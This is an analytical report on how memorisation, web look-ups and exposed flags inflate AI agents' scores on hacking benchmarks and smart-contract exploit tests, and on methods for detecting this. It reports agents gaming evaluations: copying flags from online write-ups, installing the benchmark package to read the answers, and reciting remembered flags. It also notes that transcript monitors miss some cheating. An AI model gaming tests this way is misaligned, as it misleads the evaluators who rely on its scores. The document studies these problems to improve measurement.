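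A model may be able to identify a flaw but not exploit it. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, agents had to attack software with a publicly catalogued flaw. In about 57% of runs, the agent named the right flaw but failed to build a working exploit.

General knowledge of this kind is a legitimate part of skill, and human experts rely on it too. Copying a flag is cheating by almost any definition. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built the task. A model that recalls a solution from its training breaks no rule, but its success is as poor a guide as a copied flag to how it would do against a new target.

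Web search is harder to classify. AISI allowed internet access in some of its tests because a capable human attacker would have it. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) points out that human contestants normally start by searching for similar flaws and techniques. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows searches for a general technique but counts a search for the challenge's own write-up as cheating.

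That rule suits contest puzzles, because no write-up existed when the human teams competed. It suits old flaws in real software less well, because criminals can use published exploits. An evaluator estimating how much damage attackers could do with known flaws should probably allow such searches, but one measuring skill against new targets should not.

### A simple model of inflation

Suppose a model would solve a share *p* of the tasks through skill alone, and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of them. It passes all the memorised tasks and a share *p* of the rest, so its measured success rate is

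*S* = *m* + *p*(1 − *m*) = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*).

If skill stays at 20% for a year while later knowledge cutoffs raise *m* from 0 to 30%, the measured success rate rises from 20% to 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 44%. That rate more than doubles, although the newest model is no better at hacking than the oldest.

The formula assumes that memorised tasks are as hard as the others. The model's score would stay at 20% if it had memorised only tasks it could already solve, and would rise to 50% if it had memorised only tasks it couldn't solve. Easy challenges probably have more write-ups, because more teams solve them, so the real inflation may be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

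Memorisation can lengthen a time horizon too. Suppose a model's success falls with task length at a slope of 0.7, and it has memorised 30% of the tasks at every length. To reach 50% overall, it only has to solve 29% of the tasks it hasn't memorised, which makes its 50% horizon about 2.5 times as long. To reach 80%, it still has to solve 71% of them, so its 80% horizon is only 1.6 times as long. If the memorised share *m* rose from 0 to 30% over a year with no gain in skill, the 50% horizon would appear to double about every 9 months, and the 80% horizon about every 18 months.

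### When the slope changes

Memorisation can make growth look faster or slower than it is. Measured growth is usually too slow when every model has memorised the same share of the test, because the memorised tasks raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. The table compares two models released a year apart.

| Case | True skill | Share memorised | Measured success | Growth in measured odds |
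|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memorisation | 20% to 40% | 0 | 20% to 40% | 2.7-fold |
| Same share memorised | 20% to 40% | 30% | 44% to 58% | 1.8-fold |
| Rising share, rising skill | 20% to 40% | 0 to 30% | 20% to 58% | 5.5-fold |
| Rising share, no gain in skill | 20% | 0 to 30% | 20% to 44% | 3.1-fold |

The share memorised is most likely to rise while the training cutoffs of successive models move past the publication dates of a test's solutions. This was true of Cybench in 2024, but the training data of models trained in 2026 could include write-ups of all its tasks. Once every model in a comparison has a cutoff later than all the solutions, differences in cutoff matter much less. The share can still rise if newer models memorise more of their training data, or if their developers train them on similar challenges.

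### Old contests against live ones

Lee and colleagues tested the same agents on old challenges and on contests that were still running, whose solutions nobody had yet published. Their system, CTFusion, sits between the agents and the contest website. It enters all the agents as one team and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the experiment barely affects the public ranking. It also keeps a separate record for each agent, so one agent's success doesn't close the challenge to the others.

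The researchers tested three models, each with two agent programs called EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each pairing of model and agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt. The live tasks came from five contests in July and August 2025. The older tasks were 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on contests held between 2017 and 2023.

| Model | Agent program | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
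|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Assuming the two sets of tasks are equally hard and memorisation caused the whole gap, the formula gives *m* = (14.4 − 6.3) / (100 − 6.3), or about 9%. Memorising that share of the tasks would more than double the score of a model that solves 6.3% by skill.

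But the live tasks may have been harder. Lee and colleagues roughly measure difficulty by the weights that the website CTFtime gives contests, based on participation, past results and votes. The live contests had an average weight of 39.6, against 31.6 for the old ones. Two demanding contests, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, raised the live average, and the other three live contests had weights below 25.

SekaiCTF alone can't explain the gap between live and old tasks. Five of the six combinations solved none of its 37 challenges. But the published percentages imply 176 live challenges in total, so leaving out SekaiCTF would raise the average live score from 6.3% to at most 7.8%, little more than half the score on the old tasks. Smaller differences in difficulty across the other contests could still explain part of the gap, and nobody knows how to convert a CTFtime weight into a success rate.

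Lee and colleagues tried to isolate memorisation by telling D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. On the old tasks, GPT-4.1's solve rate fell from 14.4% to 9.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12.8% to 10.0%. Together they solved 35 of 360 instead of 49, a drop of 29%. D-CIPHER averaged 5.4% with the same two models on live contests, so the instruction removed just under half of the gap between old and live tasks.

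That is only a rough estimate of how much memorisation contributed. An instruction can't make a model forget, so some recall may have remained. The instruction may also have discouraged the model from using legitimate knowledge, which would exaggerate the effect. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

He and colleagues summarise the result differently, saying that removing 71 memorisation events lowered success by 29%. This summary combines two separate experiments. The 71 events were web look-ups by another version of the agent, and Lee and colleagues never recalculated a score after removing identified memorisation events.

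The gap was similar across models, which is the most useful result for estimating growth. Each of the three models scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on the old tasks as on the live ones, and they ranked in the same order on both sets. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.1, success rose about 1.5-fold on the old tasks and 1.4-fold on the live ones. The old tasks therefore give scores that are too high but growth between models that is about right, as one would expect when they all predate every model's cutoff. However, this is a small sample of three models, all with low scores.

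### Searching the web during a test

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, which nearly doubled its score on NYU CTF Bench, from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of these and followed a published write-up in the other eight. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and read the answer from it.

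Cheating could account for the entire gain. The two percentages are averages over three models and 180 challenges, and they correspond to 68 and 130 solved tasks, a difference of 62. The instructions encouraged searching by requiring every plan to begin with a web search, and their sample plan suggested looking for "techniques and solutions".

Kouremetis and colleagues, of the security company Dreadnode, gave agents web tools without telling them to search. They ran 22 models once each on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, nearly always through web search. Counting only clean passes lowers the success rate to 26.1%. For 20 of the 22 models, the overall score was about 1.1 to 5 times the clean score. Of the other two, one passed two tasks without cheating, and the other neither cheated nor passed any.

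These ratios overstate the inflation, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the task anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a strict warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Clean passes rose from 132 to 174, as this selection from their results shows:

| Model | All passes, no warning | Clean passes, no warning | Clean passes, strict warning |
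|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 14 |
| All 22 models | 210 | 132 | 174 |

If the clean passes under the strict warning are the better measure of skill, cheating inflated the overall score by about a fifth rather than three fifths, and GPT-5.4's score by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 5. Under a milder rule, Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks without cheating, one more than it had passed with the help of cheating. These are single runs, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can change a model's result by about four tasks.

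Without a warning, total passes are almost flat across the three Opus models, while clean passes fall from 15 to 8. An evaluator who counted every cheated pass as a failure would conclude that Anthropic's models were getting much worse at hacking. Rerunning the cheated tasks without web access would give a fairer result.

It is unclear whether web cheating grows with capability. CAISI examined Cybench runs by 11 models and found four successes that relied on solutions looked up online, one by OpenAI's o3 and three by its more capable successor, GPT-5. Growth would look too fast if more capable models cheated more, but four cases are too few to establish that they do. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how often a model tried to cheat and how many tasks it solved cleanly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports no clear trend with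 capability, although every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

But an attempt inflates the score only if it succeeds, so the inflation still grows if newer models try equally often but find the answer more often. CAISI warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat.

### Tracing where each flag came from

A flag checker accepts a correct flag whether the agent broke into the target or found the answer elsewhere. To find out which had happened, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed each attempt from its log of commands, outputs and reasoning in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* They ran six leading models with D-CIPHER on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench, and analysed the 1,056 runs in which a valid flag appeared.

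A solve counts as earned through execution if the agent carried out a real attack on the target and the flag then appeared in the target's output. Two language models from different companies judged each step of the log separately. Security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of those labelled as earned.

By this standard, 72.9% of the flags came from an executed attack. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers could verify, such as decoding a message without running code. The remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, had neither kind of support. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small set of contest challenges, to 31.0% on Cybench.

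Detectable memorisation accounted for few of the 171 unsupported cases. In 151 of them, the test environment exposed the flag, so the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 cases involved recall or an outside source, and human reviewers classified nine of those as recall. In one, an agent repeatedly failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway.

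The nine cases are a minimum, because a log shows an agent's actions but not how it came to choose them. If a model remembers an attack from a write-up and carries it out, its log looks the same as that of a model that discovered the attack itself, and both solutions count as earned. Checking logs therefore catches memorised flags much more reliably than memorised solutions.

Requiring evidence of an executed attack lowered every model's score by a similar proportion, between 17.4% and 22.6%. Even if the oldest model in a trend had the largest correction and the newest had the smallest, growth between them would change by only about 7%, a tenth of a doubling. The correction varied much more between benchmarks, from 11.4% to 29.8%, so changing the tests partway through a trend could distort it more. But all six models were among the strongest available in mid-2026, so these figures don't show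 whether older models would need the same correction.

### What detectors miss

Some contamination detectors look for statistical signs of memorisation in a model's answers, such as unusually little variation when it repeats the same task. Milner and colleagues point out that these methods assess a whole benchmark, not individual solves. They can suggest that a model has seen the test, but not which successes an evaluator should discount. They also can't detect that an agent read an exposed flag or looked one up during the test, because neither affects what the model learned.

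Simple checks on the logs also perform badly. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looks for suspicious words in the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the execution-backed solves and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished them. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one task and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

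Evaluators therefore use language models to read whole transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving a reviewer model a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. CAISI found it useful to start with a reviewer that flagged too much, then check the flags by hand and refine the criteria. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewer model often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they also searched for telltale phrases and had people review disagreements.

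Estimates of how common cheating is depend heavily on how it is counted. On Cybench, Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of all logs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Kouremetis and colleagues themselves found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, but their agents had dedicated search tools, and a search for the contest's name counted as cheating even if it turned up nothing useful.

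The kind of task matters as well. Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* reports that recall from training was the most common confirmed form of cheating in an audit of AI agents that write secure code. Public code repairs may be easier to recall than contest flags, or that audit's methods may detect recall better.

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports. Web look-ups are therefore unlikely to explain its 4.7-month doubling time, though transcript review can't rule out that models recalled memorised solutions without saying so. Asking the models about cheating can't replace this review, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

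AI companies are less open about such checks on their hacking tests. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a general-knowledge exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector found three more cases of cheating. But Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the four companies in their study that publish cyber evaluations, including Anthropic, and found no description of a similar audit of the cyber results.

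### Why private tests are not immune

If evaluators keep a test private, a model can't have been trained on its exact solutions. It may still have been trained on write-ups of similar tasks, because the people who design private challenges use the same kinds of flaws, tools and tricks as everyone else. A newer model may have been trained on more of these write-ups, so it can score higher even if nobody leaked the test.

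Suppose 30 of 100 private tasks closely resemble challenges that competitors wrote up during the past year. A new model trained on those write-ups solves 60% of the 30 tasks, up from 20% for the previous model, while the success rate on the other 70 stays at 20%. The overall score therefore rises from 20% to 32%. That rise reflects a real gain in useful skill if real targets resemble public challenges as often as the private tasks do, but exaggerates the gain if they do so less often.

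However, related write-ups don't always help. Peng and colleagues tested six agent programs that could consult stored security knowledge, which in many programs includes contest write-ups. Three scored markedly higher without it, one rising from 42 to 57 points, mainly because with it they retrieved material that didn't match the target and pursued the wrong kind of attack. The stored knowledge helped consistently only when it contained tested exploits for the specific flaw. Knowledge absorbed in training may transfer better than retrieved text, so write-ups seen in training could still affect scores on private tests. To estimate the size of that effect, evaluators would have to compare their private tasks with published write-ups and report separate trends for tasks that resemble those write-ups and tasks that don't.

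## How do post-cutoff test sets work, and where do they fail?

In post-cutoff testing, evaluators score a model only on tasks whose solutions became public after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so the model can't have memorised those solutions. The method needs tasks with reliable dates, so it suits smart-contract thefts, which leave a time-stamped record on the blockchain. It doesn't stop an agent from looking up a solution during the test.

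### Separate windows or a common one

Evaluators can give each model its own test window, starting at that model's cutoff, or use one window for all models, starting after the latest cutoff. Suppose thieves steal from four suitable smart contracts a month, and an evaluator compares two models whose cutoffs were 12 months and 3 months before the test. Separate windows would give the older model 48 contracts and the newer one 12, while a common window would give both the same 12.

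Giving each model a separate window, starting at its own training cutoff, keeps more tasks. But the models are then tested on different contracts, so a difference in score may come from the contracts rather than the models. This distorts dollar totals most, because a model tested on more contracts has more money to take. A common window, starting at the newest model's cutoff, avoids this problem but limits every model to the newest model's tasks, which are always the fewest.

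A common window also has to open later whenever the evaluator adds a model with a later cutoff. They must then run the older models again on the new tasks, which is impossible once a company withdraws those models. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the company planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three strongest models in the original SCONE-bench study.

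Fixed test sets also stop being post-cutoff once models are trained on newer data. Peng and colleagues describe a set of 15 software flaws, 73% of which became public after GPT-4's cutoff, and another set, CVE-Bench, with flaws from 2023 and 2024. Neither set is post-cutoff for a model trained on data from 2025. Peng and colleagues conclude that time windows can delay contamination but not end it.

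### How the window for Opus 4.5 moved

Xiao and colleagues first tested all ten models on the 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after 1 March 2025, a date they described as the models' latest knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 17 of the 34 and took roughly $4.5 million, Gizmodo reported.

The published study now has a different result. For Opus 4.5, Xiao and colleagues count only the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June 2025, of which it exploited 13 (65%) for $3.7 million. They still use the March window for the other nine models, so the study no longer tests all the models on the same window.

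The revision came quickly. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (skybrian, 2025), a link post dated 5 December, quotes the March version. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025), dated 11 December, quotes the June version.

Xiao and colleagues give no reason for the change, but Anthropic's dates suggest one. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), published the day Opus 4.5 was released, gives the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as March 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* defines this as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The training data can run months later. Sonnet 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of January 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025.

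Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 says the model's public web data ends in May 2025. The team probably started the first window at the reliable cutoff, then moved the start to 1 June after learning that the training data ran through May.

The move hardly affected the trend, and the published doubling time is 1.3 months in both versions. It had a larger effect on Opus 4.5's success rate, which rose. If both versions use the same runs, the model had exploited only 4 of the 14 contracts from March to May (29%) that were removed. If memorisation had been inflating the success rate, removing them should have lowered it, because those are the contracts the model was most likely to have read about.

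The 14 removed contracts had supplied about $0.8 million, about $0.7 million of it from WebKeyDAO, which thieves robbed in March 2025. FPC supplied another $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 must have exploited WebKeyDAO, because FPC and all the smaller contracts together come to only $3.9 million.

The team could return all ten models to a common window without new runs by scoring them only on the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June. This would remove WebKeyDAO from the older models' scores as well, and every point on the trend line would come from the same test.

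### Whether June was late enough

Anthropic's help page on training data has since given a later cutoff for Opus 4.5, August 2025. An earlier version of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives March 2025 for Claude Opus 4. The table compares these dates with the SCONE-bench windows.

| Model | Training data ends | Window opens | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | March 2025 | 1 March 2025 | up to 1 month |
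| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 1 March 2025 | up to 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 (public web data) or August 2025 | 1 June 2025 | none, or up to 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | up to 1 month |

Sonnet 4.5 has the longest overlap. If the window for Opus 4.5 was moved to June because of when its training data ends, the window for Sonnet 4.5 would move to August for the same reason.

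The overlaps matter most for the richest contracts. Thieves robbed FPC after 1 June 2025. If they did so before the end of August, Opus 4.5's training data could have included accounts of the theft, and FPC supplied nearly all of that model's revised total. Opus 4.7's training data may also have included accounts of the Truebit theft in early 2026.

However, contamination from the last months of training data is probably light, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. The training data of a model trained soon after the event includes only a little of that writing. This is one reason a model's reliable cutoff comes before the end of its training data. Opus 4.5's poor result on the contracts from March to May also suggests that recall helped it little.

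### What a small set costs in precision

A later window is safer but smaller, and a small test gives an imprecise success rate. The rate of interest is the one the model would achieve on a large collection of similar contracts. If a model exploits *x* contracts out of *n*, a standard 95% interval for small samples, the Wilson interval, is

(*x* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (*n* + 3.84) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96).

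For 13 of 20, the centre is 14.92 / 23.84, or 63%, and the margin is 19 points either way. Opus 4.5's true success rate could therefore plausibly be from 43% to 82%.

The 2026 update by Cheng and colleagues returned to a common window, with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. The simplest textbook formula gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, so the uncertainty has to be calculated another way. A model with a true success rate of *r* exploits all 12 contracts with probability *r*¹². That probability is 2.5%, the usual limit for one end of a 95% interval, when *r* is about 74%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as that.

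| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, after 1 March 2025: 17 of 34 | 50% | 34% to 66% |
| Opus 4.5, after 1 June 2025: 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| Opus 4.5, March to May 2025: 4 of 14 | 29% | 12% to 55% |
| Mythos Preview, 2026: 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Ten models pooled, all dates: 207 of 405 | 51% | 46% to 56% |

These ranges are wide compared with the growth the test is meant to measure. Opus 4.5's range runs from 43% to 82%, and the odds of success are about six times as high at the top as at the bottom. If the odds double every 2.0 months, as calculated from the endpoints in the original study, that range equals about five months of progress.

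Telling two models apart takes far more contracts than either window contains. If one model has a true success rate of 50% and another 65%, an evaluator who tests them on different contracts needs about 170 contracts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2026 set gained 12 contracts in under five months, and at that pace collecting 170 would take more than five years. A common window also reduces the number needed, because both models are tested on the same contracts and differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

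On the 2026 set, Opus 4.7 missed Makina, so it exploited at most 11 of the 12 contracts. If it exploited the other 11, its total differs from Mythos Preview's by one contract.

### Stated cutoffs and what models know

A stated cutoff is a single date for a training process that mixes many sources. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead estimated cutoffs from models' answers to questions about the news. A language model drew about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The team checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, whose answers they judged too unpredictable to know beforehand. The same language model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and the team used a statistical procedure to look for dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

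Many models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may reflect separate phases of training. Here are some of their results:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Changes found in the answers | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
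| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2023, March 2024 | September 2022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | September 2021 |

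Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. For most developers' stated cutoffs, the model's knowledge fades before the date given, so an evaluator who trusts the date discards some usable tasks but doesn't let in contaminated ones. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge seems to continue for about seven months after its stated cutoff, so trusting that date could let in contaminated tasks.

The procedure finds the point where a model's knowledge falls sharply, which is not necessarily where its training data ends. One model in the study got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) about events after its cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses and grading errors. A model that had learned about a few per cent of later events in training would get similar results. That could be enough to inflate a dollar-based score if those events included the most valuable contract.

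A model's cutoff can also vary between sources in its training data. *Dated Data* (2024) presents models with successive versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and finds the version that each model predicts best. For many models, the date of that version was very different from the reported cutoff. The causes included old text in new collections of web pages and imperfect removal of duplicates. This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which developers of the leading models usually don't provide.

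A model's knowledge of world news is therefore only an indirect guide to its knowledge of smart-contract thefts. Evaluators could check more directly by applying Pęzik and colleagues' method to the thefts. They would give the model no tools and ask it which contract was robbed in a given week, how much was taken and what the flaw was. Correct answers about thefts after the supposed cutoff would show that the test window starts too early.

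### Data added later in training

The May 2025 date in the system card for Opus 4.5 applies only to public information from the web. Anthropic also trained the model on data from other companies, paid contractors, consenting users and its own staff and systems, and gives no end date for any of these. The model then went through what the company calls substantial post-training. Any of these other data sources, or the post-training, could include security material from the summer of 2025, which might explain why the later help page gives August.

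Using the release date as the cutoff avoids the problem, because a model can't have learned from events after its developer finished it. Peng, Wu and Zhou did this in their re-evaluation of EVMbench. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a release date is a firm limit only for models that anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers could update it later, so the evaluator should also record the exact version.

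Under this stricter rule, evaluators have to wait longer for tasks. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, almost six months after its SCONE-bench window opened, so few if any of the 20 contracts in that window would count. All 12 thefts in the 2026 set count for Opus 4.5, but not all of them count for Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in spring 2026. Opus 4.5 exploited at most ten of the 12, since it failed on both Truebit and Makina.

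### Old flaws in new contracts

A post-cutoff theft can exploit a flaw that predates the cutoff. Developers often copy code from existing contracts, flaws included. Part of Opus 4.5's success on FPC came from attacking other tokens that contained the same flawed pattern. If a thief robs one contract in January and a near-copy in July, a model with a May cutoff may have read a full account of the flaw, but the July theft would still count as post-cutoff.

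Hiding the targets' names doesn't rule out memorisation. Peng and colleagues describe a test that anonymised all its targets so that models couldn't recognise them, but point out that a model can still remember how to exploit a type of flaw.

Recognising an old flaw in new code is a useful skill that real thieves use. Contracts that copy old flaws distort a growth estimate mainly if they make up a larger share of the test for some models than for others. Evaluators can measure how similar each new contract is to those robbed before the cutoff, then report results for close copies separately. If 5 of the 20 contracts in the June window were close copies and Opus 4.5 had exploited all five, its score on the rest would be 8 of 15 (53%), compared with 13 of 20 (65%) overall.

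### Which date a task should have

A flaw can become publicly known before the theft that exploits it, and an auditor's report may precede the theft by months. In Xiao and colleagues' scan of contracts with no known flaws, the models found a flaw four days before a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000. If someone had described the flaw publicly during those four days, the date of the theft would have been too late to mark when the flaw became known.

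The problem is greater for ordinary software. Open-source developers usually publish a fix in their code, and the entry in a public catalogue of flaws may follow much later. A test that sorted flaws by catalogue date would treat many that were fixed long ago as new, including the thousands that Linux developers registered after fixing them.

The remedy is to date each task by its earliest public trace, whether a fix, an audit report, a forum post or the theft itself. Evaluators can then score the models with both the recorded dates and the earliest ones to see how much the result depends on the choice of date.

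### Whether newer tasks are harder

Task difficulty may have changed over time, so even with perfect dates, a lower score after the cutoff doesn't prove memorisation and an equal score doesn't rule it out. Scores can differ widely between periods. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 29% of the contracts from March to May and 65% of later ones. If it were equally good at both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The later contracts may also have been easier.

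An older model can serve as a control. Opus 4's training data ended in March 2025 and Sonnet 4.5's in July, so only Sonnet 4.5's could include reports of thefts between April and July, and neither could include reports of thefts from August onwards. If both models do worse on the thefts from August onwards than on the April to July ones, the later thefts are probably harder. If only Sonnet 4.5 does worse, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

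Suppose Sonnet 4.5 exploited 60% of the contracts from April to July and 40% of the later ones, while Opus 4 exploited 30% and 20%. Sonnet 4.5's odds of success would be 2.25 times as high on the earlier contracts, and Opus 4's would be 1.7 times as high. Memorisation can't explain Opus 4's ratio, because its training data can't cover the earlier contracts. Dividing 2.25 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 1.3 that memorisation could explain in Sonnet 4.5's results. The calculation assumes that a change in difficulty multiplies both models' odds by the same amount, and with a few dozen contracts it could detect only a large effect.

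### What a split by date shows

The full SCONE-bench set allows a rougher comparison. The ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, including 19 of the 34 robbed after 1 March 2025. That is 56% of the newer contracts, compared with 51% of the older ones (188 of 371). There is no sign that the models did better on contracts they could have read about.

This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. The models' true success rate could be as much as 12 points higher on the older contracts. If both groups were equally hard, a gap that large would correspond to the models having memorised about a fifth of the older contracts. Pooling the models may also hide an effect, because a contract that a weak model exploited from memory adds nothing to the total if a stronger model exploited it by skill.

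CyberGym has 1,507 software flaws, enough for a more precise test. If a tenth of them became public after a model's cutoff, and the model solved about half of both the earlier and the later flaws, the difference between the two solve rates would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The evaluator would have to date each flaw by when it was repaired and use models released before scores neared the maximum.

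Researchers can also check for memorisation in logs of the agents' commands, separately from scores. Peng and colleagues describe "soliloquising", in which a model writes out imaginary results from its tools instead of waiting for the real ones. The imagined text sometimes contains the correct flag, which the model can only have remembered. On InterCode-CTF, an older set of puzzles, this affected 38.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs, and 14.1% leaked a solution. Other researchers look for attacks that use a fact the agent hasn't yet discovered. If such signs were common on tasks from before a model's stated cutoff but disappeared on later tasks, that would support the cutoff date. If they continued in the post-cutoff set, the set's start date is too early, regardless of the model's score.

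## Can private, live or unsolved targets do better?

Post-cutoff tests depend on reliable dates, and fewer tasks qualify each time a model with later training data comes out. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using tasks with no published solution. They can keep the tasks secret, enter models in a competition that is still running, or test models on a system with no planted flaws. Each option has weaknesses.

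| Kind of test | What it rules out | What can still raise scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished tasks | Memorised or looked-up solutions, unless the tasks leak | Training on similar tasks | Outsiders can't check the tasks or the scores |
| Live competitions | Published solutions to the same problems | Training on similar tasks, help from the people running the model | Every contest has new problems and new opponents |
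| Systems with no planted flaw | Memorised solutions, as long as the flaw is unknown | Newly published flaws, traces of earlier runs | Nobody knows how hard the target is, or whether there is a way in |

### Unpublished tasks

AISI publishes its results but keeps its tasks private, so a model can't have read the solutions unless someone leaked them. The private tasks include its two older cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI says experts arranged the flaws in each range into a chain. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The longest task AISI used for its time horizons takes 12 hours.

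Evaluators can also record how far a failed attempt on a range got. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. A few difficult steps may have stopped most runs at about the same place. Counting steps gives more detail than a success rate, but some steps need much more skill than others.

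Scores on private tests have risen quickly too, which is good evidence that memorised solutions don't explain most of the growth. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, and no model had solved any of them before April 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a similar rise on the company's own hard tasks, from near zero until mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes this to better reasoning, better-chosen training data and better software around the models. The training data could have included write-ups of similar tasks, so part of the rise may come from familiarity with such tasks.

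Private ranges also become too easy. In April 2026, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the best models or show a trend. Agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms on AISI's own ranges at the time.

### What secrecy costs

Because OpenAI published EVMbench, OpenZeppelin could point out flaws in it, and Peng, Wu and Zhou could rerun its exploit tasks. Only AISI and the partners it invites can check AISI's tasks in this way.

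Two assessments by Irregular show how this can leave readers unable to interpret a difference in scores. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of the medium and hard Atomic Challenges, a private set of short tasks, at least once. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer and generally stronger GPT-6 Astra solved only 20 of 22. GPT-5.6 Sol's own average on the tasks about finding and exploiting flaws was 91% in the first assessment and 85% in the second. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether Irregular changed the tasks or the set-up, or whether the differences are due to chance.

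An evaluator could show that its tasks haven't changed, without revealing them, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes whenever the files do. It could also publish old tasks once it stops using them, or let a second evaluator run the test. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of the model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Testing a model can make private tasks less secret. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so the tasks pass through a company that could, in principle, train its next model on them. Evaluators need the company to agree not to do this.

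### Live competitions

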